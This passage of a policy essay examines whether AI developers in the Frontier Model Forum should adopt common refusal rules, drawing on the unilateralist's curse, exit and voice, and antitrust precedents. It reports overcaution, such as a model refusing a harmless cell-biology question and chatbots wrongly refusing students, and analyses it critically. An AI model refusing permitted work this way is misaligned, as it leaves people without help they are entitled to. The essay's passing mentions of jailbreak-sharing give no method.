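That last example is the strongest argument for common rules. An attacker needs only one provider to fulfil a request, so everyone's risk depends largely on the most permissive capable model. For this reason, *BioTIER* argues for a shared definition of dangerous biological content as a minimum standard for every frontier developer.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study a general version of the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, but each estimates this with some random error. The member with the most optimistic estimate acts first, whatever the others think, so harmful actions happen too often, an effect the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

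In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful, and each agent's estimate of it is V plus a random error. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula that gives 41% for the dangerous request. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Even if no agent is reckless or greedy, a single agent makes this mistake about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one agent in a group of five does is about 58%.

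Suppose five developers must each decide whether to give attack code to anyone who asks. Four conclude that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but the fifth sincerely disagrees, so an extortionist can get the code from the fifth. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone holds back enough to cancel out the group's bias towards action. The developers could share evidence until they agree, each discount their own optimism, or defer to a group decision while continuing to argue against it.

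The unilateralist's curse gives five firms a reason to adopt a joint rule that most of them would defend, but not to choose the strictest one on offer. Bostrom and colleagues show that the problem also works in reverse when any single member can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides. If the Forum's members needed everyone's consent to relax a joint restriction, the most fearful firm would keep it in place, and the group would end up with too many restrictions. The remedy in both cases is something like a majority vote, which gives the decision to the middle of the group.

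It also leaves open who should vote. The simplest option is to include everyone who could take the action, which here means the developers. But the paper acknowledges that it may be morally better to include everyone the decision would affect, especially when two of the three agents who could take an action favour it and millions of others oppose it. The same would apply if the firms favoured a restriction that most of the affected users thought mistaken. A vote among six companies reduces their random errors, but it can't correct a bias that all six share, such as fearing headlines about misuse more than quiet complaints from students.

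The model fits the release of an open-weight AI system better than it fits a chatbot's rules. Once the trained parameters are released, anyone can download and run them without the developer's permission, and the developer can't take the files back. A company whose chatbot has been too permissive can tighten its filter the next day, although one dangerous answer can still do lasting damage.

The historical record is also a problem for the principle. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents and whistleblowers who acted alone have often done good, and that it is not at all clear that more conformity would have helped, but they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats the concession as much more damaging and argues that acting without everyone's consent has mostly been beneficial. That record is some reason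 for caution about the principle, but it mostly concerns people who published or discovered something, which is different from a company giving strangers attack code.

### The case against uniformity

If every developer adopts the same mistaken rule, the users it wrongly affects can't switch to a provider without it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. A company learns that something is wrong when customers leave and it loses money, and it can learn what to fix from their complaints. It also listens more carefully to customers who could leave.

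An identical rule removes exit and also weakens voice. If all the leading chatbots refuse the engineer's request, no company loses a customer to another, and the engineer can't back up a complaint by threatening to switch. Hirschman also noticed that customers can waste their energy moving between companies whose products share the same fault. An engineer who spends a day trying five chatbots may give up without complaining to any of the companies, and each will see only a user who tried its service once and left.

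A second objection applies even if the common rule is sensible. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, argue that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their lives at will. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) calls this domination. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may never suffer any interference but depends entirely on the master's goodwill. By this standard, users would be dominated even under generous refusal rules if the firms could jointly tighten those rules at any time and users could neither leave nor contest the decision.

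A defender of the Forum can argue that withholding help isn't interference. That is fair for a single company, and for a service that people can easily do without. The argument weakens as people come to depend on AI for ordinary work, because a joint refusal then removes an option they had built their jobs around. It also weakens if the same firms help eliminate alternatives, as they might if their campaign against model copying removed cheaper competitors.

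On the present evidence, the members don't jointly dominate their users. Their models' responses differ too much, and each company could profit by breaking with the others. The republican argument still gives us reason to worry before the rules become harsh, because it concerns the firms' power to act together as much as how they have used it. Appeals and outside review could make the firms answerable for some of that power, but the only check a refused user has today is switching to another provider.

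### Open-weight models and non-members

The most obvious reply is that users can go elsewhere. The Forum has the least influence over open-weight models. None of those tested in *BioTIER* refused half of the risky questions. The strictest, GPT-oss 120B from Forum member OpenAI, refused 47.1%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones.

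Open-weight models can also be good substitutes in practice. In September 2026 the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a soap-like substance breaks open human cells, a process that helps laboratories find microbes in patient samples. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, graded the open-weight answers between 60% and 85%, and the Opus 5 answer 75%. The open-weight answers cost between 4 and 99 cents each, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5. The test used one question and one expert grader, who wasn't blind to which model had written each answer as far as the article indicates, but this is the kind of case in which a user needs another provider.

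Open-weight models largely answer the objection for the student and many working biologists. They are less useful to people whose work needs the newest abilities. A four-month lag hardly matters to someone growing cells, but it could matter a great deal to a defender who has to find a flaw before an attacker with the latest model does. A utility might also forbid its staff to send details of its control systems to an unfamiliar provider, and it may lack the hardware to run a large model itself.

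Users can also turn to developers outside the Forum, whose rules vary just as widely. Mistral's three models refused only 9% to 10% of SecureBio's risky questions, while Grok 4.20 refused more than GPT-5.5 in both rounds. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but have not published a safety framework, including Mistral, Minimax and Zhipu.

Users may not always be able to switch to a provider that doesn't follow the Forum's practices. The Forum wants to extend its information sharing to other frontier developers, and the law could spread its members' views to non-members. A California statute, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. In its publications, the Forum claims to describe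 such a consensus. A non-member could explain that it considered and rejected the Forum's practices, but its lawyers may think it safer to follow them.

This reply also weakens the safety case for a joint restriction. The more easily the engineer can get attack code from an open-weight model, the more easily the extortionist can too, and the less the restriction improves safety. Someone who defends the Forum's rules as harmless because alternatives exist can't also claim that the rules keep dangerous help out of reach, unless the alternatives are good enough for honest work but too weak, slow or inconvenient for a serious attack. That is plausible for some biology, where an explanation of a laboratory method is much less than a weapon. It is less plausible for attack code, because the engineer and the extortionist need the same code.

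### Verified access

Providers can try to avoid the trade-off by verifying who their users are. SecureBio, for example, would open its 149 dual-use questions to verified researchers with institutional oversight. A provider that could verify users reliably would help scientists without helping attackers, even if every other provider had the same rule.

OpenAI already runs several access schemes for biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply with information about themselves and their intended uses. In April 2026 the company also launched specialised life-science models for select enterprise customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), these customers must do legitimate research, work to improve human health and have strong security controls. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*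 says the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and limits the programme to select institutions with service agreements.

These conditions suit a pharmaceutical company or a large university. The student could not apply alone, and neither could a retired scientist or someone in a small laboratory without a contract. In the invented example, if verification reached 70% of legitimate users, an identical rule would wrongly refuse 6% of all legitimate users' requests instead of 20%. But all of these refusals would fall on the unverified 30%, who would be no better off than before. The companies would hear fewer complaints, because their largest customers would no longer be wrongly refused.

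Verification doesn't reliably keep dangerous users out either. *BioTIER* lists problems such as shared and faked credentials and the difficulty of checking a person's intentions as well as their identity. Even a real affiliation may not be enough. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Checking their professional credentials might not have stopped them.

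Separate verified-access schemes at least give an applicant several chances. If OpenAI rejects a small laboratory because it has no service agreement, another company may accept it. That advantage would disappear if members shared lists of approved and rejected users, because one clerk's mistake would count against the applicant at every company. Verified access answers the objection well for researchers at established institutions, but only while each company keeps making its own decisions about everyone else.

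### The claim that nobody is entitled to hazardous help

Some defenders reject the whole complaint, arguing that nobody has a right to instructions for a weapon, so users lose nothing they were owed when every company refuses. They are right about the most dangerous requests. If all six members refuse to help someone make a pathogen more contagious, that person has no alternative and no claim to one, and leaving them without one is the purpose of the rule. A uniform refusal is easiest to defend in such cases because the possible harm is enormous and few people have a good reason to ask.

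The argument doesn't apply to the student, whose question isn't hazardous. Someone turned away because a filter confused cell culture with weapons work is disputing a classification, not demanding dangerous help. They can hardly dispute it if the companies treat the classification as proof that they had no right to ask. The republican objection still holds for the same reason, since it concerns who may draw the boundary and whether anyone outside the companies can challenge it.

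The engineer's case is the hardest. Attack code is hazardous, and no company owes it to anyone. But the engineer has permission to test the utility's own systems, and other people will suffer if the flaw isn't fixed. An open-weight model may not be capable enough or may be forbidden at work, and the utility may be too small to pass a vetting process designed for security companies. In that case, the engineer has to rely on another capable developer setting a different limit from Anthropic's, which that developer can do only while it decides for itself.

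## Checking whether a joint restriction breaks competition law

Six companies can each decide independently to refuse the engineer's request for attack code without breaking American competition law, but if they agree with one another to refuse it, they may violate the Sherman Act, an 1890 statute against contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes, and anyone who loses money because of a violation can sue for three times the loss.

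Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so judges narrow the statute by asking a series of questions. They ask whether the firms agreed on anything, and whether the agreement was a naked restraint, one that limits competition and serves no wider productive cooperation. Judges usually condemn naked restraints without further inquiry. They examine other agreements, including genuine standards, under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. At that stage, judges consider whether the participants have market power and whether their standard excludes or limits more than its purpose requires.

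### Whether the firms agreed

Similar behaviour does not prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit against telephone companies because the plaintiffs described parallel conduct but no facts suggesting an agreement. A suit based only on matching refusals from six chatbots would fail for the same reason. The Forum's members did sign an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but a plaintiff who relied on it would have to show that they had also agreed on what to do with the information.

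Competitors can lawfully exchange some information. In the early 1920s, makers of maple flooring circulated average costs, freight rates, and figures on past sales and stocks through their trade association. The government saw this as a scheme to keep prices up, but in *Maple Flooring* (1925) the Supreme Court disagreed, because the members had not agreed on prices or output and the figures covered completed sales. In *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) cites the case as the Court's first approval of standard-setting by competitors. However, the dispute was about statistics, so the case is a closer match for the Forum's information sharing than for its thresholds.

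Public statements are harder to classify. In an essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An offer that rivals ignore is not an agreement under the Sherman Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge an invitation to collude under the FTC Act. If rivals reply with matching promises, a plaintiff has much stronger evidence of an agreement.

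### Naked restraint or genuine standard

In the 1930s American dressmakers complained that competitors were selling cheap copies of their designs. They refused, through the Fashion Originators' Guild, to supply any shop that stocked copies, and about 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The Guild inspected shops, held hearings and fined members who broke the rules. It argued that copying was wrong and that it was only defending its members. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the Guild, calling it an "extra-governmental agency". The Court said that even if state law prohibited the copying, the dressmakers had no right to combine to police it themselves.

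Developers who act together against model copying are in a similar position to the Guild. If they share details of the start-up behind the harmless tutoring model and all close the start-up's accounts, they are doing roughly what the dressmakers did, without the safety argument that applies to more dangerous copies.

Safety standards can also hide a boycott. Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating, and the American Gas Association twice refused to give the burner its seal of approval. Gas utilities belonging to the association then refused to supply gas to customers who used it. The company claimed that the tests were arbitrary and that its competitors had influenced the result. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, would amount to an antitrust violation, and sent the case back to the lower courts. Hovenkamp says that courts in that decade were extremely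 suspicious of private safety standards, but that they now apply the rule of reason to any standard that isn't a cover for a cartel.

The closest precedent for an agreement to slow a technology down is the Justice Department's January 1969 lawsuit against the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. The companies had shared patents on pollution controls since the 1950s, supposedly to speed up a public benefit. According to the government, they had also agreed that none of them would install a device before the others, which delayed cleaner cars by removing any reward for being first. The companies denied wrongdoing and settled the same year, accepting a court order against such agreements. Hovenkamp cites the case for the view that courts have generally not supported naked agreements to restrain innovation. Because the case settled without a trial, it shows that the government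 was willing to challenge such an agreement, but not how a judge would have ruled.

### The defence that competition is unsafe

The carmakers held back a safety improvement, whereas the Forum's members would more likely say they were restraining themselves to protect the public. The Supreme Court considered that kind of defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

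The Society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to bid against one another on price. A client had to choose an engineer on reputation and ability before discussing the fee. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer was supposed to withdraw. The Society argued that price competition would push engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed bridges and buildings could kill people.

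The Court held that judges applying the rule of reason consider only how an agreement affects competition, and that "the statutory policy precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". It therefore did not try to find out whether cheap engineering was dangerous. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a group that wanted an exception had to persuade Congress. The Court added that exempting potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

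Suppose the Forum's members agreed to refuse attack code to anyone they hadn't vetted, and defended the rule by saying that without it each would relax its safeguards to win customers. This may well be true, but it is the same argument the Society made about bridges, and the judge would have to disregard it even if every expert witness agreed.

The later case of *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is closer still, because it concerned withheld information. Some Indiana dentists jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. They said that insurers who relied on X-rays alone would make bad decisions and patients would suffer. The Supreme Court treated this as the engineers' defence again, and ruled that the dentists could not decide collectively that their customers were better off without information the customers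 wanted.

Neither decision prohibits all joint safety rules. In *Professional Engineers*, the Court accepted that professional norms can promote competition, for example by stopping deceptive offers. By the same reasoning, developers could agree to publish how often their models block harmless questions, because customers could then compare them. They could also argue that a joint rule makes the market work better because a common test costs less than six separate ones, or because buyers won't trust any model without a recognised standard.

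Standards for refrigerators and wiring exist mainly for safety, and courts regularly approve them. Under most of these standards, buyers can see which products comply and makers remain free to sell others, whereas the engineers' rule took an option away from every client. Hovenkamp accepts somewhat more restriction, writing that participants in a standards body may agree not to deploy a product the body has identified as unsafe. It isn't clear how far a court would extend that idea to an AI model's answer that some people could use to do harm and others could put to good use.

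### Market power

An agreement that isn't a naked restraint can still break competition law if its participants have enough power to restrict output, raise prices or lower quality across a market. Hovenkamp says that a standards body covering a whole industry typically has this power. The Forum doesn't cover the whole industry, so whether its members have this power depends on how a court defines the market.

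If the biology student sued over a refusal to explain dying cells, the market would probably include every chatbot that can answer, open-weight models among them, and six firms could not control it. The engineer could argue for a narrower market of models able to find new flaws in industrial software, where the six members would have a much larger share. The wide differences in what their models refuse today suggest that the members aren't using market power together, but a court would want to know what happened after the disputed agreement.

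A plaintiff can sometimes do without a detailed market study. The Indiana federation had fewer than 100 members, but it had kept insurers in some towns from getting X-rays, and the Court accepted that as enough evidence. If several leading chatbots stopped writing attack code in the same month and security professionals could find no substitute, the engineer could offer similar evidence.

### Standards that shut somebody out

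The standard example of a process that courts approve comes from commercial refrigerators, for which the National Sanitation Foundation set construction requirements. A manufacturer named Eliason sued after the Foundation rejected one of its designs, and in *Eliason* (1980) a federal appeals court sided with the Foundation. According to Hovenkamp, the court saw merit in the requirements because they gave manufacturers reasonable, objective criteria to consult before putting a product on the market, and because states could use the same criteria in their own safety rules. To win, a challenger had to show that the standard-setting body discriminated against it in favour of its competitors, or that the conduct as a whole was manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

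The Forum's published threshold reports are vague but might do fairly well by this measure. Its unpublished practice documents on model outputs would do worse, because an outside developer can't design a model to meet criteria it hasn't seen.

*Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how a few insiders can misuse a respectable process. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its dominant competitor sat on the committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that interpreted the boiler safety code. The committee's chairman and people from the competitor planned a question to the committee, and the chairman answered it in a way that made Hydrolevel's device look unsafe. The competitor's sales staff then showed the answer to customers. The Supreme Court held the engineering society liable even though it had gained nothing, because its volunteers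 had acted with its apparent authority. The Forum relies on experts employed by its members, so it could be liable for what those experts do in its name.

The insiders in *Allied Tube* (1988) did not need to deceive anyone. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electric wires in buildings, asked the association to approve its product. Plastic conduit cost less than steel and was easier to bend. Expert panels supported the proposal, which then needed a majority vote at the association's annual meeting.

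The steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its meeting. They paid the recruits' fees and expenses, told them where to sit, and directed their voting by walkie-talkie and hand signals. Few of the recruits had the technical papers needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390.

The steel companies had not broken any of the association's rules. When the plastic maker sued, Allied Tube, the largest of the steel companies, argued that influencing a code that governments adopt was a form of lobbying, which the antitrust laws protect. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was a private body that included people with a financial interest in the result, and no government had made it answerable to the public. According to Hovenkamp, the association later reversed itself under the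 threat of antitrust liability, and plastic conduit is now in wide use.

This case is a reason to doubt that wide participation gives the Forum's rules authority. Nearly 800 people voted, and the extra 230 made the result less trustworthy. Under antitrust law, participation counts in a rule's favor only if the process stops members with a stake in the outcome from using it to eliminate a competing product. The Forum's member firms wouldn't have to bring in extra voters, because they already appoint the whole board.

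### European Union law

The Forum's members also sell in the European Union, where the equivalent rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their associations, and looser "concerted practices" if they restrict competition by object or effect. An agreement restricts competition "by object" if it is harmful enough by nature that the authorities needn't prove its effect on the market. Firms can defend a restriction if it produces real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition.

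Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected in the market can help set it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and outsiders can access the standard on fair terms. The Forum's practices are voluntary, but only firms with substantial resources can join and outsiders can't read some of the documents, so the Forum could not count on this protection for everything it produces.

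European judges have also accepted some public-interest justifications that *Professional Engineers* seems to rule out. In *Wouters* (2002) the EU's Court of Justice allowed the Dutch bar to forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. The Court later held that this exception does not cover rules that restrict competition by object.

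Carmakers again provide the best warning. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an understanding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. Over years of meetings about technology, the three firms had indicated to one another that none would clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they could have. The Commission said that other parts of the same cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid, raised no concern. The partnership therefore included both lawful and unlawful technical talks, and the same could easily happen in a Forum workstream.

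### Four acts of rising risk

Suppose one member tells the other five about a phrase that gets past its cyber filters. Their agreement only commits them to exchange technical facts, and each can still compete on how quickly and neatly it repairs its model. *Maple Flooring* supports the view that this is legal, as does a 2014 joint statement, quoted by Schnabel and Crane, in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. The legal risk would rise if the member also mentioned a release date, a price or a plan to relax a safeguard.

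Publishing a voluntary test method is only a little riskier. An example is the Forum's scale for jailbreaks, which firms can use, ignore or improve on. *Eliason* would protect it if the criteria are objective and the process doesn't favour the members. That protection would be weaker if members designed the test so that open-weight models always failed, and then persuaded corporate buyers to insist on it. This would have much the same effect as the vote on plastic conduit.

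If the members agree to refuse a class of requests, they limit what they sell. For a very narrow class, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm to competition, because hardly any honest customer wants the product and each company would refuse anyway. Attack code, however, has paying customers, and a company can win them from a stricter competitor. The six firms could not defend a joint refusal by claiming that competition makes models unsafe. They would need objective criteria and a fair process, and they would have to explain why a milder measure, such as access for vetted defenders, would not be enough. The Forum's practice documents should be judged as a joint restriction if the members promised one another to follow them, and alongside the test method if they merely suggest which requests to refuse.

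An agreement to delay a model carries the most legal risk. Schnabel and Crane want such agreements to be possible, but accept that one could resemble a limit on output, which courts may condemn without weighing any benefits. Hovenkamp thinks a private, naked agreement to restrain AI innovation is unlikely to work. He reasons that competitors would choose the most profitable amount of innovation, which would almost certainly be much less than the public needs, though he allows that a powerful enough threat might overcome the courts' resistance.

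Getting an official's informal approval for the delay would not solve the problem, since the Supreme Court held in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that such approval does not legalise an agreement among competitors. The firms may, however, lobby together for a law that delays everyone's models. Antitrust law protects joint petitions to government, even self-interested ones, because elected officials make the decision.

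### How much the law deters

Developers say uncertainty about these boundaries stops them from cooperating even where they probably could. Schnabel and Crane quote Meserole's testimony that the Forum's members took a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify model copying, and had not discussed how to counter it. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they covered only released ones. It suggests that antitrust worries may rule out testing unreleased models. A March 2026 Lawfare article argues that even the perception of possible enforcement can deter cautious companies.

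The fear is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from the companies and people who talk to their staff. Firms also have commercial reasons not to show rivals their unreleased models. Schnabel and Crane concede that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too.

In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, welcomed a joint inquiry by the two agencies into new guidance and asked them to cover AI safety. According to Schnabel and Crane, the agencies had issued nothing on AI security as of early August.

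### The exemption sought through the defence bill

Democratic Senator Adam Schiff and Republican Senator Jim Banks proposed a statutory exemption on 23 July 2026. The text Schiff's office published applies to listed risks, including help with biological or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of control over an AI system, and theft or copying of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The list would probably not cover a start-up in another country that copied a model to make a harmless AI tutor.

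The exemption allows firms to exchange information and assistance about a listed risk. It also allows them to agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment or use of AI to reduce such a risk. The word "use" seems broad enough to cover a joint refusal to write attack code.

Firms that claimed the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively for safety. The bill counts a purpose as exclusive if other aims make up no more than an "insubstantial part" of it. This standard is hard to meet, especially for measures against copying that also protect revenue. Before agreeing on a delay or limit, the firms would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, but they would not need its approval or have to wait for a reply. The department could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose or if the agreement was likely to increase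 the listed risks overall.

Schnabel and Crane, who advised the bill's sponsors, think these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The burden of proof is a serious safeguard, but it helps only after somebody has sued. The bill would keep the notices secret, with no discretion to release them, so the engineer might never learn that an agreement existed. The bill states that its protection for sharing information doesn't permit boycotts, price-fixing or market division, but its protection for delays and limits has no such list. Price-fixing would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but a joint refusal to serve a category of customers might pass it.

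The sponsors compare the bill to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted the exchange of cyber threat information. Schnabel and Crane say the 2015 law may have changed little about what firms could legally do, but made them far more certain about it. The comparison fits the new bill's provisions on information but not those on delays and limits, because the 2015 law covered information and assistance, and an agreed delay might be illegal without an exemption.

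There is still a reason to want that second half. One company achieves little by restricting its model to trusted partners for two months if another releases an equally dangerous model to everybody. Schnabel and Crane also mention companies that might want to give the government more than the 30 days of voluntary review now requested, but fear falling behind competitors if they do it alone. Congress could address either problem by making the delay compulsory, which would leave less to the firms' judgement.

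Supporters have tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Representative Bob Latta made a similar proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate received the Schiff and Banks amendment without adopting it (it "was ordered to lie on the table"), although Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year.

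The AI exemption does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill that the House had passed with a Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed one. On 2 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities wanted the defence bill to extend the 2015 cyber protections, which a stopgap preserves only until 11 December. Congress was therefore still working on the bill. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the separate bill after its introduction, and that bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

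### Suspicion of the companies that want it

The political argument sharpened in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate it. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let the established firms stop competing with each other. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes much the same view to the administration.

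Ferguson's objection applies to the combination of the two requests. It is weaker against a rule that only lets any developer warn another about a jailbreak, because such a rule makes it no harder for a start-up to compete. The objection has considerable force against agreed delays, since a leading company loses little by waiting if its closest competitors have promised to wait too.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. They also explain how to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Whether the request is a ruse depends on what developers can already do lawfully. If courts would approve genuine safety standards anyway, an exemption mainly helps agreements that courts would reject, and it is fair to ask why the companies need those. A company could sincerely reply that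 its lawyers won't let engineers talk to a competitor without a clear statute. That is a reason to protect the talks, but not joint decisions about what customers may have.

### Properly built standards and guidance letters

Hovenkamp is optimistic about private standards, though not about private restraint. Hovenkamp argues that legislators respond to too many interest groups and move too slowly for a fast-changing technology, while experts in a standards body can adapt. About 600 private standards organisations operate in the United States, some with government participants, and courts nearly always approve reasonable processes. A standards body can control its own members, and insurers can add pressure by refusing to cover products that don't meet its standard.

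The Forum only partly resembles the kind of body that the argument supports. It has the expertise and the flexibility, but it lacks a published procedure for challenging a practice, and nobody harmed by a refusal has a vote. The cases that Hovenkamp relies on also mostly concern manufacturers whose products a standards body rejected. Manufacturers usually know about a rejection and can afford to sue, while a refused user may not know what the rule is or where it came from.

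The panel of antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, also mostly opposed an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needed special protection. The most common answer was that such agreements needed no exemption but that agency guidance would help. The Chamber doesn't name the respondents or count the answers, so the answers are a poor measure of how many experts agree, though they are useful examples of expert reasoning.

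One respondent warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies weigh competition against safety at all, arguing that *Professional Engineers* may forbid it and that officials could later excuse other restraints to serve other social goals. That respondent preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one respondent would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

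A group of companies can seek guidance on a particular plan by describing it to the Justice Department, which replies in a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. ProMarket recommends a business review letter for a coalition of companies using AI for cyber defence, so that the coalition does not become a front for an illegal cartel.

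Such letters often take months, as Schnabel and Crane point out, and they don't stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. A company that has just found a dangerous jailbreak can't wait that long. But the Forum could request a letter for a standing procedure that sets out who may attend a workstream and what they may discuss, for example, and then use that procedure in every emergency. The Justice Department normally publishes both the request and its answer, so users would learn more about the Forum's joint practices than they would from the secret notices in the Schiff and Banks bill.

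### The limit of the legal test

If the Forum circulates a paper on the dangers of attack code, and each member separately decides to refuse such code to unvetted users, the firms have made no agreement and have probably broken no law. The engineer is still refused the code, as under an agreement, and still had no part in the decision. Congress could make an explicit agreement lawful by passing the exemption, but that would not make the six firms better judges of what a small utility needs.

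Suppose the six firms find that their new models can break into most water utilities, and secretly agree to hold the models back for 60 days while the utilities repair their systems. A judge might well find the agreement illegal, and under *Professional Engineers* could not excuse it on the ground that it had prevented an attack on the water supply. The Court's reason was that private firms should not decide when the public is better off without competition. This reason concerns who has the authority to decide, and it can be right even when the firms' decision would have saved lives.

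## Checking whether broad participation gives the rules authority

Defenders of the Forum can claim authority for its rules because so many of the leading developers take part. Their argument has four premises:

1. More participants bring more knowledge, so the rule is more likely to be right.
2. When all the leading developers follow the rule, none of them can win customers by being the laxest.
3. When rivals accept the same rule, it is more than one firm's opinion.
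4. A rule with these qualities has a better claim to be followed than a rule without them.

If all four are true, a rule from a broad group of developers has a better claim to be followed than one company's own rule.

### Knowledge, laxity and independence

A larger group usually knows more, but how much new participants add depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six firms each estimate how dangerous it would be to release some attack code. Each firm's typical error (its standard deviation) is 1, and half of the variance comes from errors that all six share because they hire similar people and read the same research. Averaging their estimates reduces the typical error to 0.76. Adding six more firms of the same kind reduces it only to 0.74. Suppose the original six instead consult one engineer from a water utility, whose estimate is no better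 than a single firm's but is wrong for unrelated reasons. If they give that estimate the same weight as their own average, the typical error falls to 0.63, so in this example they learn more from the engineer than from six more AI companies.

The reward for laxity disappears only if the laxest developers join and follow the rule. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which belongs to the Forum. The grades cover each company's safety practices as a whole, so they don't show which chatbot is most permissive. In SecureBio's tests, xAI's Grok 4.20 was stricter than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Still, if all six members refuse an attacker, the attacker can try developers that don't follow the Forum's practices.

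Persuading those developers to join may require a softer rule. According to a Scholars Strategy Network brief on certification schemes, a standard can't be so strict that the first companies to adopt it fall badly behind their competitors, or so lax that it becomes meaningless. The Forum's vague thresholds, which depend on what counts as "significant" help, may already reflect a compromise among six firms, although scientific uncertainty could explain them just as well.

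Agreement among rivals is some evidence that a rule isn't just one company's opinion. Anthropic presented its draft jailbreak scale as its current thinking. The Frontier Model Forum's version, which executives from five member firms endorsed, uses four scores that correspond to the draft's four axes. Google and OpenAI compete with Anthropic, so they had a reason to object to a scale that favoured Anthropic's models. But rivalry does little to correct for an interest that all the firms share. None of the five has much reason to object to a feature that makes everybody's jailbreaks look minor, such as a low score for abilities that other models already offer.

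Even a well-informed rule may lack authority. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule. If an institution has that right, people have a reason to comply with its rules, or at least not to interfere with them, whatever they think of a particular rule. A club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason.

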